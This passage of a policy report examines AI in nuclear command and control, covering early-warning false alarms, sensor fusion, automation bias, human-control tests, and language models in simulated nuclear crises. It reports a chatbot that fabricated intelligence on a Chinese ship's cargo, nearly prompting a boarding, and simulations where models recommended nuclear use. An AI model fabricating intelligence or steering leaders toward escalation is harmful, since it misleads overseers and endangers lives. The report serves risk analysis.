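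The Pentagon has moved faster outside the nuclear mission. In December 2024 it announced four pilot projects to expand generative AI to 15 uses, from command and control to software development. Scharre and Depp say that it has since used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning during operations in Iran. Tools that planners trust in a conventional war could later appeal to nuclear planners, but their use in Iran is not evidence that nuclear planners have adopted them.

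Researchers in China's Strategic Support Force connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The Chinese military also uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat support. Saalman thinks China's H-6N and H-20 bombers may have some automated decision aids. She also expects AI pattern recognition to help the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, hit moving ships. None of these systems is described as advising a leader on nuclear use.

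Work on autonomous aircraft is further along but less closely connected to nuclear weapons. AI agents have flown an experimental American combat drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. Saalman sees such tests as a sign that the United States is developing uncrewed aircraft to work alongside nuclear ones, and perhaps for future nuclear missions. But a test flight beside a nuclear-capable aircraft does not give a drone a nuclear role, and most F-15E missions are conventional.

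### What modernisation makes possible

Many parts of American NC3 use analogue technology, and the armed forces are only now replacing it with digital equipment. Most uses of AI require this change, since a learning program needs digital data and a computer to run on. Hays expects digital systems to be faster and more resilient, but warns that they are also vulnerable in new ways to cyberattack and electronic interference. Upgrading a radio terminal makes it easier to add AI later, even if the upgrade itself includes none, perhaps through a software update that outsiders would never hear about.

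Modernising NC3 remains a priority. In Pentagon testimony to Congress in April, Kadlec (2026) listed it alongside modernising submarines, missiles and bombers. Gebara (2026), testifying for the Air Force the same month, described a renewal of the whole nuclear enterprise, from the aircraft and missiles to the command and communications architecture.

Responsibility for NC3 is divided among several organisations. The commander of STRATCOM leads the overall NC3 enterprise. The under secretary for acquisition manages the NC3 capability portfolio, as Correll told the Senate, and the Air Force runs its own share as a "weapon system". Hays thinks too many organisations still share the work. If he is right, even the Pentagon may find it hard to keep a full list of where AI is used in NC3.

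Hays also says that NC3 modernisation must align with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and forces across all the services. This creates an indirect route for AI. If the Army trained software to pick out missile launchers in satellite images and shared the results over the common network, STRATCOM could receive them without having bought an AI system for nuclear use. Such software would comply with the general limit Congress set in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the human actions needed to carry it out.

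### Russia, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan

The SIPRI survey does not cover the other six nuclear-armed states. The evidence is harder to use for the four of them that matter most to this debate. The European Leadership Network's 2023 study shows that Russia, France and the United Kingdom are interested in AI for warning and decision support, but it does not show that they use it.

Writers on Russia often cite Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, and the Poseidon underwater drone. Perimeter dates from the Cold War, long before modern machine learning, and Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, so neither is evidence of whether Russian officers now use machine learning to interpret warnings.

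There are a few signs of AI in France's conventional equipment. Saalman mentions French work on AI for targeting and reconnaissance in upgraded Mirage fighters. The Thales image accelerator, which helps pilots examine pictures of the ground, is for the Rafale, which also carries France's air-launched nuclear missile. That use is only distantly related to French nuclear command, which runs through the president.

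The United Kingdom's nuclear force is entirely submarine-based, so it has less need than a state with silos for software that saves minutes during an attack. It could still want AI for intelligence or maintenance. The earlier argument about very short missile flight times suggests that Pakistan may have a motive to automate. That is a good reason to watch for a Pakistani programme, but it is not evidence that one exists.

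### How much integration has already happened?

Three recent assessments seem to conflict. In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Scharre and Depp say nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise.

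Most of the conflict between these accounts arises because they describe different things. Shanahan is writing about NC3 systems themselves, while Scharre and Depp are ranking the Pentagon's priorities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. If an analyst used a language model to summarise reports on Russian submarine movements and pasted the unlabelled summary into a briefing for STRATCOM, the Nuclear Threat Initiative would count this as AI in the nuclear enterprise. Shanahan would not count it as direct integration, though he has warned about this kind of summary. Scharre and Depp would class it as intelligence analysis, one of the areas where they say the Pentagon is concentrating.

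Official definitions allow all of these readings. US Air Force doctrine, quoted by Saalman, describes the service's NC3 weapon system as equipment consisting of terminals, radios, communications devices and supporting gear. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Hays reports, lists functions, including attack warning, nuclear planning and presidential conferences. An AI program on an intelligence analyst's computer falls outside the Air Force's list of equipment, but it performs a function on the Review's list if its output helps to characterise an attack.

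Shanahan's sentence is too broad, because software that guards NC3 networks is part of NC3 on almost any definition, and Cotton testified to an intention to bring machine learning into the nuclear architecture. It would be more accurate to say that nothing in the SIPRI survey or the American testimony shows a state giving machine learning control over a launch or relying on it to decide that an attack has begun.

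The Nuclear Threat Initiative's claim about the "nuclear enterprise" is well supported if the term includes the weapons laboratories and aircraft maintenance. Its claim about intelligence is plausible, since intelligence agencies serve both nuclear and conventional commanders. Its case for targeting and decision support is weaker, because it cites armed forces' use of such tools in conventional operations in the wars in Ukraine and Iran and infers that nuclear operations are following.

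## Would AI make a false warning of attack more or less likely?

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Its designers can always make one error less likely by changing how much evidence the system requires before it raises an alarm, but this makes the other more likely. AI might reduce both by distinguishing missiles from everything else more accurately. It may well do this for routine errors, but rare, convincing false alarms are a harder problem, and the risk from them depends heavily on whether an independent check is kept alongside the software.

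### From sensor data to a warning

An infrared satellite records heat over a large part of the Earth's surface, and software searches the recording for a bright spot that moves like a rocket. A radar receives echoes from an object, and other software joins them into a track. A computer uses the track to estimate where the object came from and where it will land. Staff check the result before they report an attack.

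Rule-based programs have done this work for decades, but newer methods are being introduced. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists considered AI immature but agreed that it was already part of early warning and signals processing (FAS, 2025). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes filtering software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for odd patterns that point to a broken sensor.

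AI is also used for fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder program does this with more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, whose data used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner write that it has helped operators assess threats faster. But speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy, and there is little public evidence of how often such programs are wrong.

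### The false alarms on record

In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system misinterpreted them and reported a missile attack. Staff quickly realized that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a Soviet attack. The sensors had not caused the error. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

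Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers meanwhile checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and found no sign of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the satellite check came six minutes after the alert, and that new procedures later kept training tapes off the main system. Keeping simulations apart from real data remained difficult. *False Events* (1980), a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the defense secretary, reports that in March 1980 a simulated target registered as real during tests at a radar site that was not yet operational.

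In June 1980, a fault in a computer that sent messages from NORAD to the other command centres caused two false warnings. The computer's routine message gave the number of missiles launched, normally zero. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so on 3 June SAC's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The warning sensors showed nothing unusual, so commanders took no further action. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning came back and SAC's crews went to their aircraft again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and changed the format of the message.

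Published accounts of these alarms contain errors. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when he heard that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo published by Time that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead, but there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

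On 26 September 1983, satellites in the Soviet Oko early-warning system registered sunlight on cloud tops as rocket plumes, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, and screens at a command centre south of Moscow showed five American missiles. More than thirty reliability checks confirmed the attack. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the alert registered at the system's highest confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that it was false. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two reasons: the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and Petrov knew that the system was new and relatively untested.

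Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate his role. The Pacific Research Institute says that procedure required him to authorise a retaliatory launch, but Nazir and Imtiaz and the German research institute bidt say that his duty was to pass the warning on. His superiors could still have rejected it. The thirty checks probably all tested data from the same satellites. If so, they could have revealed a broken circuit, but not that a working sensor had detected a cloud rather than a missile.

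Machine learning might have prevented the false alarms of 1960 and 1983. Given enough recordings of moonrise or sunlit cloud, a program could learn to reject them. Chinese engineers are working on this kind of problem. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites two studies of false alarms in infrared satellites by researchers connected with the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy. But designers who had not foreseen that the moon could cause an alarm would have had no reason to collect recordings of it. Better analysis of the sensor data would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the sensors were right. A simple rule, without AI, could have exposed the error by comparing the number of missiles on the screen with the number the sensors were tracking.

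### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 warning periods. These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret. The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability. If *p* is the prior, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, Bayes's rule gives the answer:

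chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In quiet times, the prior probability of an attack in any warning period might be 1 in a million. Over 100 million periods there would be 100 attacks. The detector would catch nearly all of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. In a grave crisis, the prior might be 1 in 100. The same number of periods would then contain a million attacks, and the same detector would catch 999,000 of them and give 9,900 false alarms, so about 99 per cent of alarms would be real.

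The prior probability of an attack is a political judgement, and advisers can get it badly wrong. If they think an attack has a 1 in 100 chance when the true figure is 1 in 10,000, they will treat an alarm as almost certainly real when it has only a 50% chance of being real. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, when a rival is moving forces and sensors pick up more ambiguous activity.

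A second detector of the same quality could be added, with the alarm raised only if both report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly report an attack in 1 of every 100 million periods. In quiet times, that many periods would produce about 100 real alarms and one false one, so an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. If the detectors always make the same errors, the second adds nothing and the probability that an alarm is real stays at 1 per cent. The table also gives the cases in between, all with a prior of 1 in a million.

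| Arrangement | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1% |
| One detector, improved to give a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 99% |
| Two detectors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 50% |
| Two detectors that share 1 in 10 of their false alarms | 9% |
| Two detectors that share all their errors | 1% |

A tenfold improvement in one detector does far less to reduce false warnings than adding an ordinary second detector that fails for different reasons. But if even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both detectors, half of that benefit disappears.

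### When one program reads every sensor

Dual phenomenology is the American rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must agree. Fusing their data can undermine this rule. If one machine-learning program combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the sensors are still independent, but everything the commander hears has passed through the same software, and an error in that software affects both sources at once.

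To match the two independent detectors in the example, the program could give only one false alarm in 100 million periods, including any caused by its own faults. If each period lasts an hour, that is one false alarm in more than 11,000 years. Ordinary operation could not last long enough to show that a program meets this standard, so its users would have to rely on simulated tests and on their confidence in its design.

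Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and shortens detection time. Dual phenomenology gives up some of these benefits in return for a separate confirmation. Richter and Tom found Chinese studies, several by authors connected with the armed forces, that use machine learning to merge measurements from many sensors and identify ballistic missiles. China has built the radars and infrared satellites it would need for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks this safeguard. They infer this cautiously from published research, and a state that publishes papers on fusion may still require separate confirmation before it launches.

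Fusion removes the independent check if the fused verdict replaces the separate sensor reports, however many sensors feed the program. Operators can still compare the sensors if each keeps its own chain of analysis and the fused picture is advisory. Richter and Tom suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor would be a sign that China was preserving independence. Even these could share errors if the same engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

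An article in War on the Rocks describes a fictional American sergeant who has always checked alarms against his sensor's settings and raw data. After a modernisation, he can no longer see the raw data behind a machine-learning alert, so he cannot tell whether it is a mistake. In 1979, the officers used raw data to recognise that the alarm was false, which they could not have done with such a system. Time pressure makes the loss worse, because people tend to accept a machine's high-confidence alert when they have only a few minutes to question it.

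### Learning from attacks that never happened

The shortage of training data affects some tasks much more than others. States often test missiles and launch satellites, so there are many recordings of real launches. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American alarms, reported that sensor signals led duty officers to confer 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980, and that fewer than 100 of these events a year appeared to threaten North America. Software can learn from such records to recognise a launch, but they contain no example of a nuclear attack. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context.

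Designers can train a program on simulated attacks in place of real ones, but the simulations contain only what the designers thought of. A simulated American first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, and a program trained on it might have rejected a warning of five as implausible, as Petrov did. It might also have rejected a real attack that began with five missiles.

Training on simulated attacks can also make a program's confidence scores misleading. Engineers might use equal numbers of attacks and quiet periods so that the program has enough attacks to learn from. Unless they correct for this, it will calculate its scores as if an attack were as likely as not. With the error rates in the example, it would put the probability that an alarm was real at 99.99 per cent when the true figure in quiet times was 1 per cent. A commander who did not know how the score was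 calculated would be badly misled.

Conditions also change after training. A rival may introduce a new missile, or a satellite may pass over terrain at an angle missing from the training examples. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* therefore recommends testing under realistic conditions, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also warns that an enemy could poison the training data or design inputs that distort the analysis. An attacker would most obviously do this to hide a real strike, but could also cause repeated false alarms until operators stopped believing the system and disregarded a real warning.

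### Does faster warning buy time?

The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time to think. Chatham House makes this case, and some Chinese scholars go further. Saalman cites a Dalian Maritime University academic who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that where nuclear-armed states distrust one another, better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information.

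In Blair's reconstruction of the American response, about three minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' report, so even instant analysis could save no more than that at this stage. AI could give the President an earlier first report, but it would do little to speed up independent confirmation by ground radars, which cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon. He would be safer if he used the extra minutes to wait for the radar, but if his advisers treated the first report as sufficient, he might decide before the radar could contradict it.

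Time also matters because forces react before leaders decide. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a warning system should be judged on more than accuracy, and that leaders need a chance to reassess before they take steps the other side can see. In the American alarms, aircraft took off or started their engines within minutes. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see such an alert and set off one of their own. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Faster software could increase this risk if it triggered such precautions sooner.

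### Fear of missing the attack

All of this assumes that a state wants to avoid false alarms above all. *Fear of False Negatives*, Saalman's 2018 article on China's nuclear posture, reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom's summary, their writers were mainly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives, unlike American military analysts.

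A state that fears a disarming strike wants more sensitive sensors and faster analysis, and Su and colleagues write that this fear can drive wider and faster adoption of AI and autonomy. Earlier warning is most useful if the state can act on it, so the state also has a reason to keep its missiles ready to launch. A 2015 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment explained that this appeals to China because launching before its missiles are hit would make its deterrent more credible against American missile defences and precision weapons. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* argues that China's move towards launch on warning in turn gives it more reason to use AI to process warning data.

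People can easily underestimate how many false alarms this fear could cause. Suppose the state in the example makes its detector more sensitive, so that it misses 1 attack in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but gives ten times as many false alarms. Over 100 million quiet periods, it would catch an average of about 0.1 more attacks and give 90,000 more false alarms. The chance that any one alarm was real would fall to 0.1 per cent. A government would probably accept this trade-off only if it expected to lose everything in the attack.

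The evidence that China is following this path is suggestive but mixed. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China's radars and infrared satellites let it launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates. Richter and Tom add that a Chinese military research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. In 2024, the retired colonel Zhou Bo argued that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

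Richter and Tom conclude that the Chinese military probably prefers technical fixes for false alarms to political or procedural safeguards that would slow its response. They may be right, but their evidence comes largely from engineering journals, where one would expect to find technical fixes. Any rule about how many sensors must detect an attack before a launch would be secret, so it would be unlikely to appear there.

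If fear of missing an attack drives states towards automation, better software solves only part of the problem. The Tsinghua report proposed another solution, hardening missile silos so that enough weapons survive a first strike. A state that can retaliate even if it had no warning of an attack does not need to act on a doubtful alarm.

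## Does keeping a human in the loop keep humans in control?

Early warning supplies only part of what a leader knows when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The rest comes from intelligence reports, staff estimates and prepared options, and software can influence all of these even when only a person may give the order. Keeping a human in the loop ensures that no launch happens unless someone orders it, but that person may still lack an accurate picture, a real choice or enough time to question what the staff say.

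### How software influences a decision it does not make

AI begins to influence decisions when it selects what people see. Satellites and intercepts produce more material than analysts can read, so a program sorts it and puts some items at the top of the queue. An analyst can challenge a report that appears on the screen, but not one that the program filtered out. Similarly, a language model that cuts forty pages to one drops most of the caveats, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

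Estimates of an enemy's intent are harder to check than descriptions of the present. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, explains that a commander can judge a tool that describes the present by its data quality and test record. These indicators help least when the tool predicts what an enemy will do. Even the outcome may not show whether the prediction was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. In a nuclear crisis, the most important questions are often about intent. A satellite image of missile launchers leaving their base cannot show whether the rival is preparing to attack or trying to protect them.

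Software can also draft and rank the options. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander. The option at the top of such a list becomes the default, and a President with a few minutes to decide is unlikely to ask what the list leaves out. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

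### One report, from satellite to President

Suppose that, during a crisis, a program examines a satellite picture of a rival's missile base and mislabels six fuel trucks as mobile launchers. The table shows how the mistake moves up the chain of command.

| Stage | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Image program | It labels the vehicles as launchers, with a moderate confidence score | The other possible labels, and how well the program performs on pictures like this one |
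| Intelligence analyst | A language model combines the label with a press story and an allied report, and drafts "launchers are probably dispersing" | The score, which has become the word "probably", and the fact that all three items rest on the same picture |
| Regional command | Staff copy the finding into an assessment: "multiple sources indicate dispersal" | Any sign that AI produced the finding |
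| STRATCOM | Another program uses the assessment to estimate the rival's intent and rank options | The fact that a judgement about intent depends on the identification of six vehicles |
| President's briefing | An officer says that the rival is dispersing its missiles and may be about to launch | Everything but the conclusion, unless someone asks |

The most damage occurs at the analyst's stage. Suppose the staff initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the rival was dispersing its launchers, and that such a picture is four times as likely if the rival is dispersing them as if it is not. By Bayes's rule, one picture raises the chance to about 31 per cent. If the staff treat the label, the press story and the allied report as independent evidence of equal weight, they will arrive at about 88 per cent, because they will have counted the same picture three times.

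Something similar reportedly happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst working for US special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write the finding up as a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the operation.

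All these accounts come from one CNN story with four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not commented. If the story is right, it supports two opposite readings, and *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, gives both. One is that the human in the loop worked, because officials verified the information before acting. The other is that people came close to a grave decision based on information a machine had made up. The check came late, and nothing in the report's format had prompted it. Officials facing a missile warning might have no time to check. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them.

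### Shanahan's two statements

Shanahan had described this kind of failure in his September 2025 article. His first concern was that when several AI models feed one another, a small mistake in one can have disproportionate effects further up the chain, and the models together may behave in ways nobody programmed. People under stress and short of time are more likely to trust the output, so the error goes unnoticed and affects the next round of reports. An enemy could start the process deliberately, for instance with a faked recording of a leader or disinformation designed to set off warning indicators.

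His second concern was systems outside NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. Even if a state keeps AI out of its nuclear systems, its President's view of a crisis could therefore depend on AI without the President knowing. AI agents add to the difficulty because their behaviour may become hard to predict as they learn. Shanahan wanted governments to map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous. He called exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, since no simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

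A year later, Shanahan said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that developments since the article had made these risks worse. He argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions and increasingly acting on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He also warned of "epistemic capture", calling it more insidious and potentially more dangerous than automation bias, which he described as undue confidence in machine outputs.

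Taken with his main argument, the contrast suggests that epistemic capture occurs when AI has shaped so much of what commanders know that they have no independent basis for doubting it. An officer with automation bias fails to check the raw data available to him, whereas a captured officer who checks finds only material that the same or similar models have already processed. If this reading is right, training in scepticism would help the first officer much more than the second, who needs a source of information that does not depend on AI.

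Small Wars Journal (2026) uses a similar term, "epistemic delegation", for a different problem: private firms increasingly produce the knowledge that armed forces act on, without firing a weapon or authorising anything. The firms may not know they are doing this. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), officials at the AI company Anthropic learned only afterwards that the US military had used its tools to plan a raid into Venezuela. One official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

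Shanahan describes plausible mechanisms but does not measure how often they operate. The ship incident supports his account of how an error outside NC3 can spread, though it involved a boarding operation rather than a nuclear decision. His claim about hidden influence is hard for outsiders to test, because influence that nobody notices leaves no public record. A government could test it by tracing every statement in a sample of past briefings to its source.

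### What the experiments show

Psychologists have found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they would have done better to follow it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment in a security setting, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign it at random, and people who have learned a lot about AI may differ in other ways too. The results therefore do not show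 that a short introductory course would do more harm than good.

*AI nuclear integration*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put 113 participants in a simulated nuclear crisis and gave some of them an AI adviser. Those whose adviser had repeatedly proved right launched pre-emptive nuclear strikes at more than three times the rate of people who had no adviser or had seen theirs fail at least once. The three groups averaged fewer than 40 people each, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. In a further test, participants who had experienced a simulated catastrophic failure during training seemed to return to their own reasoning. This result is more useful because armed forces could copy the training cheaply.

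Neither experiment can show how often a nuclear officer would accept a false assessment. Officers train for years, work in teams and follow procedures that require confirmation from separate sources, all of which should reduce automation bias. Other features of their work could increase it. A system that watches for attacks will be right day after day simply because no attack comes, which gives its users the long run of good experience that made people in the forum study too trusting. Officers in a real crisis would also be tired and frightened, unlike volunteers at a computer.

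The results may apply better to presidents and prime ministers than to the officers. Most leaders have no technical training and little practice with the warning system, so they are more like the general public in Horowitz and Kahn's samples. An experiment meant to inform nuclear policy should therefore test the whole chain, including the officer who writes the briefing and the politician who hears it.

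### Where the saved time goes

Faster staff work, like faster warning, could leave leaders more time to think. Whether it does depends on what sets the deadline.

When missiles are already in flight, their arrival time sets the deadline for the President's decision. If his briefing is prepared faster, he can use the minutes saved to think, unless his advisers press him to decide sooner or use the time to present more options.

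Most nuclear crises would begin well before any launch, however, and Shanahan notes that leaders may then have days or weeks to decide. In that period, each side's deadline depends partly on how fast it thinks the other can act. Suppose both sides need twelve hours to plan an operation, and one acquires software that cuts this to three. The other fears losing the initiative and speeds up to match. Both save nine hours of staff work, but neither leader gains any time to think, and each has less time to find out what the other is doing.

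Evidence from conventional warfare suggests that armed forces tend to use the time AI saves to act faster. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they increasingly treat human judgement as a bottleneck to remove. It cites reports, which it acknowledges are politically contested, that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, senior officers from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China similarly warned at a defence summit in Singapore that AI is speeding up battlefield decisions so much that people cannot evaluate them fast enough to act rationally.

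Nuclear commanders have reasons to act more slowly than conventional ones, because they do not need to strike hundreds of targets a day and an unnecessary nuclear strike would be a catastrophe for both sides. But a conventional war fought at machine speed could already have escalated by the time they have to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that any government will hand the launch decision to a machine, but lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation among the ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

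### Competing tests of human control

Governments and researchers use several phrases for the human role they want to preserve, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying another. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement, for example, concerns human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not specify what the person deciding must know. The table lists the minimum each phrase would require if a government took it seriously.

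| Test | Question it asks | What it would require in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Did a person take a positive step before the system acted? | Locks and codes that software cannot bypass; no action if the person does nothing |
| Human on the loop | Could a person have stopped the system in time? | A clear display of what it is about to do, a working stop control, a long enough delay and an operator who is paying attention |
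| Human judgement | Did a person weigh the decision, or only approve an output? | Time, access to the underlying evidence, a second opinion from a different source, and freedom to say no |
| Meaningful human control | Do people understand and answer for the whole process, including the information in it? | Tested systems with defined tasks, trained users, labels on AI-generated material, records of who relied on what, and an official responsible for each system |

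Engineers can largely verify the first test by inspecting a system's design. The second also depends on timing and on whether communications survive. Human judgement is much harder to verify, because the record may look the same whether an officer spent five minutes thinking or simply waited five minutes before approving.

The operation against the Chinese ship would have passed the first test even if the boarding had gone ahead, because people ordered it. It would have failed the third if nobody had rechecked the evidence. Meaningful human control would require labels on AI-generated material, and these might have prompted the check much earlier. Shanahan similarly argues that national security leaders should require explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

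"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the phrases and the vaguest. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition, so that Washington and Beijing cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. A workable definition would probably cover programs whose failure could change an assessment of whether an attack is under way or imminent. A definition limited to the final order would be easy to agree on but would leave out most of the influence described here, while one covering every program that informs a leader would be nearly impossible to apply because it would include weather forecasting software and word processors.

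### Human error and tested tools

Intelligence reports were losing their caveats long before AI. In 2003 the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on the invented claims of a defector code-named Curveball. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that critics of AI-assisted analysis overlook such parallels with existing intelligence work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds the literature on the subject mostly negative and argues that the fears raised there, though not unfounded, cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. It surveyed that literature by searching the internet with a chatbot, so its finding is a rough guide to opinion.

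Adding a human reviewer does not always reduce mistakes. A hypothetical tool gives a wrong answer in 100 of every 10,000 cases. An officer who reviews its work catches 80 of those errors but also rejects 2 per cent of the 9,900 right answers. Together they make 218 errors, more than twice as many as the tool alone. If the officer rejected only 0.5 per cent of the right answers, they would make about 70. The benefit of human review therefore depends on how well reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones, which an armed force can measure and improve.

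In nuclear decisions, the type of error matters more than the number of errors. A state with a secure second-strike capability might sensibly keep a reviewer who makes more mistakes overall, if nearly all of them are refusals to believe that a real attack has begun.

The case for AI tools is strongest where developers can test them against known answers. Software could flag that three reports rest on one satellite picture, find the sentence in a source that contradicts a summary, or compare a new translation with an old one. These checks would make the President's briefing easier to question. Developers have no known answers for testing estimates of a rival's intent in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan accepts that people will always be highly fallible, but denies that this makes AI the right answer in every case.

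The wide use of AI outside NC3 makes testing more urgent. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, within five months. Analysts who work separately tend to make different mistakes, so one may notice another's. If they put the same question to the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

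## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers outside government cannot observe a language model working in a nuclear command staff, so they test models in simulated crises. The results depend heavily on the model and the rules of the simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put far more questions to more models and found that each recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about crises.

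### How a simulated crisis works

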